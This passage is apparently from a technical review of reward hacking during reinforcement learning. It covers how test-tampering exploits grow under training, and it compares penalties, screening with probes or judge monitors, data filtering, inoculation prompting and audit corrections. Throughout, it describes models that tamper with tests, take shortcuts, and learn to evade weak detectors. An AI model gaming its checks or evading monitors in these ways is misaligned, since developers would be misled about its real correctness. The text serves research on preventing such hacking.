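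Li and colleagues ask why the hack fraction changes in real training. Their baseline is the ideal policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF. This policy scales each response's probability according to its reward alone. Correct answers and exploits earn the same reward, so their ratio on each prompt would not change.

Their answer is that all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Under exact gradient training on N prompts, the probability π(y | x) of answer y to prompt x changes according to

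d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) × the sum over all prompts x′ of Cov[r(x′, y′), K]

Here r is the reward for an answer y′ to prompt x′. K measures how much an update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The covariance is over the policy's own answers to x′. An answer y therefore becomes more likely if, across all prompts, the answers that earn reward are the ones whose updates also make y more likely.

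The formula becomes much simpler for a wrong answer that has the same probability p on every prompt and spreads equally well between all of them. Let u be its universality and V the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. On a prompt that accepts the wrong answer, its advantage (before GRPO's division by the standard deviation) is 1 − V. On a prompt that rejects it, the advantage is −V. Averaging over prompts gives

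u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The push on the wrong answer is roughly its universality minus the pass rate, multiplied by p and by a constant for how strongly it spreads. Shared parameters therefore make the answer more likely if its universality is higher than the pass rate, and less likely if it is lower. The same condition applies in the example with 90 leaky prompts, where exploiting was advantageous as long as its acceptance rate was above 60%.

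The pass rate started at about 0.475 and rose during training. By this formula, an exploit that worked on 70% of prompts would start with a push of +0.225, which would fall to −0.2 once the pass rate reached 90%. The formula doesn't include the verifier's overall error rate.

The experiments broadly agreed. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell from 0.128 to 0.025, and the policy ended with 97.4% correct answers. When all prompts shared the same wrong answer, the hack fraction rose to 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0%. This rise is uncertain because the ten runs varied widely. Their median was 0.11, below the starting value, but one run reached 0.56.

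The learning rate made a large difference. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from its starting value with the Adam optimizer:

| Learning rate | Wrong answer works on one prompt | Wrong answer works on all prompts | Final reward, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

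Shared wrong answers did better than isolated ones in every row, but whether either kind gained or lost depended on the learning rate. The final rewards were nearly identical, so a developer choosing a learning rate by reward could easily pick one that makes most accepted answers wrong.

Giving each prompt its own copy of the transformer removed the effect of universality, confirming that shared parameters were responsible. The separate copies ended with 95.9% accuracy when the same wrong answer was accepted for every prompt.

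The outcome depends on where the model already makes the mistake, as well as on universality. In the main experiment, when a wrong answer was accepted on a quarter of the prompts, those prompts accounted for 68% of the model's total probability of giving it. On most of the other prompts, the model never produced it, so training on them did little to reduce it. In another experiment, the model was about equally likely to give the shared wrong answer on every prompt, and training made that answer less likely even when it was accepted on half of them.

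This affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues trained a model that had learned both a wrong answer shared by all 64 prompts and a separate wrong answer for each prompt. They then compared two verifier repairs that each removed 64 accepted errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared answer and 90.9% when they removed the separate ones. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the difference was 38 points. Reward was at least 0.973 in all these cases, so they could not have identified the better repair from the reward or the number of errors removed.

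The simplified formula predicted the direction of the push between prompts in 70% of the individual cases that the researchers checked, and the part of the effect it leaves out was about as large as the part it covers. No one has yet measured these quantities in a large language model.

Zhang's programming experiment gives some evidence about natural errors that are specific to individual tasks. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward and another used the extra tests. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 updates the two sets of runs differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests held steady from the start of training, and the untrained model had made the same mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that low universality may explain this, although the isolated wrong answers in their own study became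 rarer. The models in Zhang's study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

### When exploits gain on correct answers

Moya and colleagues, in their work on verifier errors, give a more general condition for the growth of exploits. It needs no assumption about how many prompts share an exploit. They divide all responses into correct answers (G), exploits (H) and rejected responses (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. For each group they take the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the group's probability fastest, on a logarithmic scale. Call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N. If q is the share of accepted responses that are exploits, then q grows under exact gradient training whenever

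(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, measures a side effect of learning the task. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. This could happen if both kinds of accepted response share a format and the exploit is easier to produce. The term is negative if learning to solve the task moves the policy away from the exploit.

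The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Together, the two terms can make a small exploit share shrink and a larger one grow under the same verifier.

The simplest case is a model with one prompt, three possible responses and a separate adjustable score for each. If p is the total probability of the two accepted responses, the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct answers changes at the rate

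(1 − p) × (probability of the exploit − probability of the correct answer)

If the exploit has a probability of 0.2 and the correct answer 0.1, the rate is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the exploit's lead grows. If the probabilities are swapped, the correct answer's lead grows instead. The verifier rewards both responses equally, but training widens the lead of whichever one is more common at the start.

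A policy can produce more correct answers even as exploits make up a growing share of its accepted responses. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% while the exploit share of accepted responses rises from 25% to 40%. Correct answers then increase from 30% to 36% of all responses. If the exploit share instead rises to 60%, correct answers fall to 24%. Correct answers decline only when the shift toward exploits outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

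Moya and colleagues observed both outcomes in a simulated task. Reward rose whether the initial exploit share was 10%, 30% or 50%. Correctness also rose at 10%, but it rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients is not, in general, enough for a developer to detect such a decline and reverse it.

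The argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose the verifier accepts two different responses to a prompt, P and Q. In one world P is correct and Q is an exploit, and in the other it is the reverse. RLVR uses only the verifier's reward, which is 1 for both responses in both worlds. With the same random choices, the two training runs are therefore identical at every step, and so is everything that a developer could compute from them. Three limits follow:

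- **Detection:** a monitor can't distinguish a world where every accepted response is correct from one where some are exploits. Its chance of raising an alarm is the same in both.
- **Identification:** even if the developer knows that exploits exist, any rule for deciding whether a given accepted response is correct will be wrong at least half the time in one of two possible worlds.
- **Selective control:** no correction can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers, because an update that lowers exploits in one world lowers correct answers in the other.

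These limits apply to any version of group DRO, JTT or Learning from Failure that computes its weights from the verifier's rewards. Such methods may work on a particular task, as training twice did in the example where the first policy failed only the sound prompts. But they aren't guaranteed to work, and training longer with the same verifier can't show whether they have.

The same is true of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It limits how far the probability of exploits can change, but not in which direction. If the average KL divergence from the starting model (the usual measure of drift) is 0.02, that probability can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. In the multiplication task of Li and colleagues, a strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its original level when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt. Training would have lowered the fraction without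 the penalty. Accuracy was 82.1% with the penalty and 97.8% without it.

Prior knowledge helps by ruling out some possible worlds. A developer who knows that an opening phrase alone can never answer a question can exclude every world in which such a response is correct. The argument with P and Q then no longer applies to those responses, and the developer can count them and track their growing share from the record alone. A weaker observation, for example that exploits tend to be short, excludes no worlds, since some short answers are correct.

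Knowing which prompts are sound also helps, because every accepted response to a sound prompt is correct. But it doesn't show which accepted responses to the leaky prompts are correct. That is why worst-group training could rule out policy A but couldn't distinguish B from C.

Moya and colleagues note that even after prior knowledge has removed the ambiguity, a developer still has to find an update that reduces exploits without reducing correct answers, which may be hard in a model with shared parameters. Knowing about an artifact also helps only with the exploits that have it. For the rest, someone has to check individual responses for correctness, and each check rules out the worlds inconsistent with its result.

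## Screening, penalizing or prompting for known exploits during training

A developer who knows of an exploit can often build a detector, meaning any check that flags rollouts as likely exploits. The detector might compare files before and after a run, query a judge model, or apply a probe to the policy's internal activations. The impossibility results don't rule out such detectors, because the developer's knowledge of the exploit comes from outside the verifier's rewards. The developer can then screen flagged rollouts by removing them from the policy update, or penalize them by lowering their reward. A third option, which needs no detector, is to explicitly request the exploit in the training prompts.

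### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier prompt had 4 correct answers, 4 exploits and 8 failures. If the detector flags exactly the 4 exploits, a penalty of p lowers their reward from 1 to 1 − p before GRPO computes the advantages. With p = 0.5, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415, so each exploit gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.415 = +0.30. Because this advantage is positive, training still reinforces the exploits, though less than it would without the penalty.

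The last two columns of the table show a harder prompt, with 4 exploits, 12 failures and no correct answers.

| Penalty | Correct answers | Exploits | Failures | Exploits, harder prompt | Failures, harder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
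| 10 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

On the harder prompt, a penalty of 0.5 halves the exploits' reward but also halves the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so their advantage stays at +1.73. A penalty of 0.99 would also leave it at +1.73. A penalty of exactly 1 makes all the rewards equal, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Any penalty above 1 gives the exploits an advantage of −1.73.

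An exploit gets a negative advantage when its reward is lower than the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a share s of the honest attempts succeed, that average is s, so the condition is

p > 1 − s

To discourage the exploit, the penalty has to be larger than the failure rate of honest attempts. On the first prompt, 8 of the 12 honest attempts fail, so the threshold is 0.67. On prompts where all of them fail, the threshold is 1, so only a penalty larger than the reward for passing discourages the exploit on every prompt.

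With a very large penalty, the update discourages exploits but barely favors correct answers over failures. With p = 10, failures on the first prompt get an advantage of +0.49 and correct answers get +0.74, because both have rewards far above those of the exploits. This effect disappears once exploits become rare. False alarms do more lasting harm, because a correct answer that the detector flags gets the same large penalty.

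Suppose the detector flags a share ρ of the exploits and a share φ of the honest attempts. The average reward is then 1 − ρp for exploits and s − φp for honest attempts, and the condition becomes

p > (1 − s) / (ρ − φ)

With ρ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83 on the first prompt and from 1 to 1.25 on the second. These thresholds account only for the average exploit. The 10% of exploits that the detector misses still receive their full reward, so training still reinforces them.

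A developer who doesn't know these rates could use a penalty that adjusts during training. *IR³* (2026) proposes a penalty weight that rises when measured hacking exceeds a chosen ceiling and falls when hacking is below it.

### Strong and weak penalties in practice

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition programming problems, using penalties on both sides of this threshold. The prompt permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took one in only 0.9% of attempts. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, minus λ times a detector's score between 0 and 1. The detector was a small classifier that used activations the policy had already computed while writing its program, so it added little computation to training.

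In one set of runs, the training data included problems whose visible tests expected a wrong value, so only a shortcut could pass them. The table gives results on new problems with correct tests. A "correct" program passes both the visible and the hidden tests without a shortcut.

| Penalty weight λ | Exploits among passing programs | Correct programs per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 5.8% |
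| 0.5 | 81.3% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 15.6% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues explain that at weights up to 1, a detected shortcut can still rank above an honest failure. Even a weight of 1 is usually too small, because the detector's score rarely reaches 1 and a flagged exploit therefore keeps a small positive reward. If every honest attempt at a prompt fails, normalization turns that small reward into a full-sized advantage.

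The threshold doesn't determine the outcome of every run. When the researchers continued training at a penalty weight of 1, exploits fell to 0.0% of passing programs between steps 260 and 360. In another set of runs, where all the training problems had correct tests, a weight of 2 worked about as well as 10. Exploits made up 2.4% of passing programs at a weight of 2 and 4.7% at a weight of 10. For a larger policy with 14 billion parameters, exploits made up 95.9% of passing programs without a penalty and 4.0% with a weight of 10.

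These results depend on a detector that Jiang and colleagues trained on a very large set of labeled attempts from the same kind of environment. In a different coding environment, their preferred version scored an exploit above an honest response only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An alternative version reached 92%. A developer would have to measure the detector's performance again for each new environment.

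### A penalty without labeled exploits

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a detector without any examples of the exploit. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They recorded the model's activations on 60 pairs and averaged the difference within each pair to get a direction d in the model's internal representation that corresponds to taking a shortcut. On 20 further pairs, the shortcut sentence always scored higher along d.

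Their method, advantage modification, has four steps:

1. Compute a score for each rollout by projecting its activations h onto the direction, s = h · d.
2. Standardize the scores among the rollouts for the same prompt, z = (s − mean) / standard deviation, where the divisor is never less than 0.1.
3. Lower the reward r of every rollout with a positive z, using one of the two formulas below.
4. Compute the GRPO advantages from the new rewards.

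The additive form subtracts an amount that grows with z:

r′ = r − αz

The multiplicative form scales the reward instead:

r′ = r × (1 − α σ(z))

Here α sets the strength, and σ is the logistic function that reward models also use.

Wu and Tang are inconsistent about which activations the method scores. They define the method using the activation at the prompt's last token. All rollouts for a prompt share that token and everything before it, so they would all have the same score. Every z would then be zero, and the method would have no effect. Elsewhere they describe projecting each rollout's own activations, and their results make sense only if they also did this during training.

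Wu and Tang's experiments used small language models and LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, but a loophole let the policy tamper with the tests. Wu and Tang compared advantage modification (α = 2) with two other methods, a penalty from a judge model and the removal of the shortcut direction from the activations while the policy wrote its responses. They measured exploitation with the loophole open and accuracy with it closed.

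| Method | Phi-4-mini, exploits | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, exploits | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive form | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative form | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative form did best but still left many exploits. Ordinary training without the loophole gave 15.2% accuracy for Phi-4-mini, so the method recovered most of the lost performance. The judge came fairly close, although it was prompted only to check whether a response seemed to exploit the evaluator, with no description of the loophole.

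The rule for penalty size explains much of the difference between the two forms. For a positive z, σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1. At α = 2, the multiplicative factor is therefore between 0 and −1, and an exploit loses at least its whole reward. At α = 1, the factor is between 0.5 and 0, so the exploit keeps part of its reward and can still rank above a failure. Wu and Tang found a matching drop on Phi-4-mini, where the exploitation rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and changed little at higher values.

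The additive penalty gets weaker as exploits become more common. An exploit with a reward of 3.5 ranks below a failed program that compiles only if it loses more than 3, which at α = 2 requires a z above 1.5. Suppose all exploits have the same score and all other rollouts share a lower one. If 4 of 16 rollouts are exploits, their z is 1.73, which is enough. If 8 of 16 are exploits, their z is 1 and they keep a reward of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the penalty is too small once exploits make up more than about 31% of the rollouts. Wu and Tang offer a different explanation, that the multiplicative penalty reduces high rewards the most and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

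By the same formula, the multiplicative form should cancel the reward of any correct answer whose score is even slightly above average, including on prompts with no exploits. But when Wu and Tang used it in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini's accuracy was 15.0%, almost the same as with ordinary training. The cancelled rewards may act like random verifier errors, which do much less harm than systematic ones.

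### When correct answers are scarce

A penalty threshold of 1 − s means that exploits are easiest to discourage where honest attempts often succeed. Even without a penalty, a high success rate makes an exploit less attractive. If a single exploit appears among many honest attempts, its advantage is roughly

√((1 − s) / s)

This is 2.0 when 20% of honest attempts succeed and 1.0 when half do.

In Wu and Tang's runs, the policy's first attempts to tamper with the tests mostly failed, and it went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, it returned to tampering, this time successfully. To test the effect of scarcity directly, the researchers capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each 256-rollout update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models, Phi-4-mini and a weaker Llama model, returned to the exploit. When the researchers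 instead used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, but the Llama model did.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B in an environment with the same kind of loophole. They made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model's success rate was 20%, 38% and 49%. Without any intervention, all ten runs on the hardest set ended with the model exploiting the loophole, compared with six of ten on the easiest. The exploit also took hold about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of the runs on that set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit.

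Panaganti and colleagues used group DRO in RLVR to reduce the weight on easy prompts. Training on easier problems to guard against an exploit does the opposite, so a developer who suspects an exploit may have to accept slower progress on hard problems in return for some protection.

### Screening against penalties

Screening doesn't require choosing a penalty size. On the prompt with 4 correct answers, 4 exploits and 8 failures, it removes the exploits and leaves 12 rollouts. If GRPO compares only these 12, the correct answers get an advantage of +1.41 and the failures −0.71. Training then neither reinforces the exploits nor directly discourages them. Mistaking a correct answer for an exploit also does less harm than under a penalty, because training ignores the answer instead of discouraging it.

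Wong and colleagues compared the two approaches in two rounds of experiments. The first, from December 2025, had three runs per setting, each lasting 200 steps. Before this training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. After training without an intervention, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its responses to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but tampered with the tests anyway.

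With perfect labels, the penalty cut the exploit rate to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. Accuracy was higher than after training without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

With imperfect detectors, penalties protected better against exploitation than screening but did more damage to learning. Across all detectors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same detector accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. A judge model that classified only about half of the responses correctly still gave some protection when the researchers used it for a penalty. It caught 85% to 95% of the exploits, and most of its errors were false alarms. When they used it for screening, two of the three runs ended in exploitation.

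The one penalty run that failed illustrates the rule for imperfect detectors. The researchers simulated a detector with 90% accuracy and took away the 3 points for passing whenever it flagged an exploit. An exploit then earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for a wrong program that compiled. They calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the exploit's average to −0.1. That penalty is 1.33 times the reward for passing, which is above the threshold of 1.25 for a prompt where every honest attempt fails.

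Screening can also fail when a detector flags too many rollouts. In one run, the detector removed more than half of them. The few exploits it missed then made up a larger share of what remained, and training quickly reinforced them.

Even with perfect labels, attempts to tamper with the tests kept growing under screening. The labels covered only responses that passed through the exploit and failed the real tests. Correct answers that also tampered with the tests stayed in the update and earned full reward. Suppose 2 of the 4 correct answers in the example also tampered. Under screening, they are the only tampering responses that affect the update, and their advantages add up to +2.83. With a penalty of 2, the four exploits add −5.66, which brings the total for tampering responses to −2.83. With a penalty of 1, the total would be slightly positive, at +1.15.

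One remedy is to train the detector on attempted exploits, whether or not they succeed. Jiang and colleagues compared training on all attempts with training only on successful ones, using problems where the policy could edit the tests. Detectors trained only on successful exploits scored an attempt above an honest response to the same problem 13% to 65% of the time, while those trained on all attempts did so at least 95% of the time. A failed attempt has a similar result to an honest failure, so a detector trained only on successes partly learns to recognize passing programs.

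In the second round of experiments, with ten runs per setting and 400 steps, most runs with a probe or judge penalty now ended in exploitation. The first round's probe had learned from exploits of the same loophole and two similar ones, but the new probe had learned from other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs in the same environment, the penalty prevented exploitation in repeats of those runs and suppressed it in new ones. The longer training may also have contributed to the failures, since a policy can learn to evade a weak detector.

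The researchers also varied the size of the penalty. A penalty of half the reward for passing didn't prevent the exploit at all. A penalty of twice the reward, scaled in proportion to the detector's score, suppressed exploits, but 40% of these runs degenerated until the policy gave almost only wrong answers. When the researchers screened with a probe, some runs still ended in exploitation, and screening with a judge was no better than a penalty.

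A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Four judge models also had similar accuracy before training, but the models trained with them performed differently, with accuracy on new problems of 19.4% for the most capable judge and 12.7% for the one the researchers used in most experiments.

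Wong and colleagues recommend detectors that catch nearly all exploits even at the cost of more false alarms, stronger judge models, and easier training problems. They prefer screening when the detector is a probe. They tested this advice in two environments without a program to run:

- **Medical advice:** the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The recommended changes lowered the rate of such agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the flaw, with either kind of detector.
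- **Short biographies:** the reward favored many facts over true ones. A strong judge lowered the exploitation rate by 86 points, but a probe lowered it by only 9.

Using easier prompts and screening made the probe slightly less effective in the biography experiment, so the advice doesn't always hold. No intervention in the study eliminated exploits without some loss of performance.

### Removing exploits before reinforcement learning

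Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. If some of those examples contain an exploit, the model may learn a tendency to use it, which the reward then strengthens. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer into a program that comes with a test. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle or by altering the files, and the researchers can check the arithmetic exactly.

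The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the test. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were exploits that o4-mini had produced without being asked.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the test. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several previously safe models began exploiting it. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test in 96.3% of its responses, while the rate stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models.

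In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The models adopted the exploit latest at 5%. Because every set was the same size, the difference must come from the share of exploits.

Khalifa and colleagues then tried several interventions on Qwen2.5-7B. One was a penalty that reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought exploitation below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the rate of correct answers continued to rise.

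This is consistent with the rule for penalty size, although an exploit earns more than a failure even with p = 0.75, because the rule depends on how often honest attempts succeed. In the best run of this study, the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, so honest attempts failed about 22% of the time. A penalty of 0.25 is just above that failure rate. On harder problems, such as those of Wu and Tang, the same penalty would be far too small. The threshold would also have been higher early in training, when the policy solved fewer puzzles, which may be why the larger penalties worked better.

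The intervention that produced the highest true reward, which counts only correct solutions, used no penalty. The researchers removed all the exploits from the fine-tuning examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same imperfect test. Exploitation stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

To filter the examples, a developer needs a trusted check of correctness, but only once, for a fixed dataset. Passing the original test is not enough, because the exploits passed it too. A penalty instead needs a detector at every step of training. Here the detector could simply compare files, since the only way to pass without solving the puzzle was to alter something the policy was supposed to leave alone. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where possible and penalties otherwise.

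Filtering the fine-tuning examples removes one source of exploits but doesn't stop a policy from discovering them. Two of the eight models found an exploit during reinforcement learning without having been fine-tuned on one, and so did the policies of Wong and colleagues.

### Asking for the exploit

The simplest change to the prompt is to forbid the exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested this with four language models and found that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits but didn't prevent them. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, prohibitions suppressed the exploit quickly but also harmed performance on the task. Correct answers fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40% with the milder one.

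Inoculation prompting adds a request for the exploit to every training prompt and drops it when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published the method at about the same time, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups used it for supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary prompts, the model learned both habits. When each training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

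Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea in a formula. Suppose training would raise some behavior to a level T*, and the untrained model shows it at a level T₀ under an ordinary prompt and T₁ under the inoculation prompt. Training with the inoculation prompt changes the behavior by T* − T₁. If a share k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, the final level there is

T₀ + k (T* − T₁)

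For example, suppose the training data favor an exploit in 90% of responses, and before training the model uses it in 1% of responses when the prompt doesn't request it and 80% when it does. If the whole increase from training with the request carries over to ordinary prompts (k = 1), the trained model will use the exploit in 1% + (90% − 80%) = 11% of responses to them, compared with 90% if it had been trained without the request. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, the measured values of k were mostly close to 1.

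The formula also predicts when the method will harm the intended behavior. If the request makes the model better at the intended behavior too, the model has less left to learn from training. In the same experiment, the researchers wanted to teach empathy without playfulness. Asking for playful responses during training prevented the model from learning either, because playful responses also tend to be empathetic.

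Wichers and colleagues' main experiments included both an exploit and a conventional spurious correlation. For the exploit, they fine-tuned a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem in general. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every example was an exploit. It could still learn to follow instructions and write valid programs from these examples.

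The spurious correlation experiment used restaurant reviews that always had a high rating if they mentioned the ambiance. The inoculation prompt told the model that such reviews had higher ratings. On test reviews where the correlation was reversed, the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that described an unrelated correlation did much worse.

The method resembles a product of experts, with the request in place of the bias-only model. This comparison is an interpretation and not an experimental result, but Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, provide most of the algebra for it. They start from the ideal policy under a drift penalty, as in RLHF, and treat the reward as a product of classifiers, one for each property that it favors:

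new probability ∝ old probability × (c₁ × c₂ × …)^(1/β)

Here each c measures how strongly a response shows one property, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. If one of the properties is unwanted, the developer wants to remove its factor from what the model learns. A reward penalty subtracts the logarithm of that factor from the reward. An inoculation prompt instead raises the probability of responses with the unwanted property in advance, so that

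log p(response | prompt with request) ≈ log p(response | prompt) + λ log c

This has the same form as log p + log b in a product of experts. In both cases, training fits the sum, and the developer keeps only the first term. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the property. In their tests, inoculation prompts and reward penalties both substantially reduced planted traits such as overconfidence. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait affected the whole response.

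A developer freezes the bias-only model, but inoculation uses the same parameters for the request to exploit and the ordinary prompt, so training can change how the model responds to the request. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training and suspect that this is why. However, inoculation requires only a sentence that makes the model produce the exploit, not a trained model of it.

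Finding the right request can be difficult. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, requests that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training also gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow any of the requests, so they couldn't be compared this way. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective.

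Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because requesting the exploit changes which responses the policy produces. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt use the exploit, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If 14 use the exploit, one is correct and one fails, the correct answer gets an advantage of only +0.26, the same as each exploit. A request that reliably produces the exploit should protect well, but it also leaves few correct answers to reinforce.

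The results so far fit this concern. In the arithmetic puzzles, inoculation nearly eliminated exploits once Khalifa and colleagues removed the request, but the rate of correct answers dropped early in training and recovered only partly. In the first round of experiments by Wong and colleagues, results varied widely between runs. Some models rarely used the exploit without the request, while others had learned it almost completely. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced accuracy the most.

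Wichers and colleagues suggest a version for reinforcement learning that would avoid part of this problem. The policy would write its responses under the ordinary prompt, and the update would treat them as responses to the prompt containing the request. The request would no longer affect which responses the policy produces, but the verifier would still reward exploits and correct answers equally.

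Some developers instead use inoculation to stop an exploit from leading to broader misbehavior. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect with a training prompt that described the model as malicious. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes a version for reinforcement learning, with a prompt that describes exploiting the environment as helpful because it reveals the environment's flaws. In the same study, fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not provide this protection.

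Inoculation's protection can depend on the prompt used later. Tan and colleagues found that several other system prompts (standing instructions to the model) still brought out the broader misbehavior in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for GPT-4.1, even with some harmless system prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked. Testing with only ordinary prompts would miss both problems.

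## Spending a limited number of correctness checks

An audit is a trusted check of whether an accepted response is correct. It could be a person reading the answer, a much larger test suite, or an exact program that is too slow to run on every rollout. Audits can do for RLVR what small sets of group labels do for classifiers. DFR can repair a network with about 100 labeled examples per group, and AFR needs only a handful for tuning. Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's own record can't reliably separate exploits from correct answers, but each audit determines whether one response is correct. However, the policy's responses change as it learns, so audits from early in training may be of little use for detecting later exploits.

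### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, which changes each GRPO update in five steps:

1. Sample rollouts and run the ordinary verifier on all of them.
2. Audit each accepted rollout with a fixed probability ρ.
3. Estimate h, the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of exploits fastest. Each audited exploit counts 1/ρ times, to make up for the ones nobody checked.
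4. Estimate g, the direction that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, from the verifier's rewards. Then remove the part of h that lies along g, which leaves v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.
5. Take the usual GRPO step and subtract a multiple λ of v.

The fourth step is included because the model uses the same parameters to produce correct answers and exploits, so making exploits rarer can also make correct answers rarer. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the accepted responses are all the correct answers plus the exploits. If the correction also leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability it takes from exploits must go to correct answers.

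Suppose a model has two parameters, and the direction (3, −1) raises the probability of a correct answer while (1, 1) raises the probability of an exploit. Their sum is g = (4, 0), and the fourth step gives v = (1, 1) − 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows how fast each probability changes under exact gradient training with λ = 5.

| Update | Correct answers | Exploits | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
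| Reward alone | +12 | +4 | +16 |
| Reward, minus 5h | +2 | −6 | −4 |
| Reward, minus 5v | +17 | −1 | +16 |

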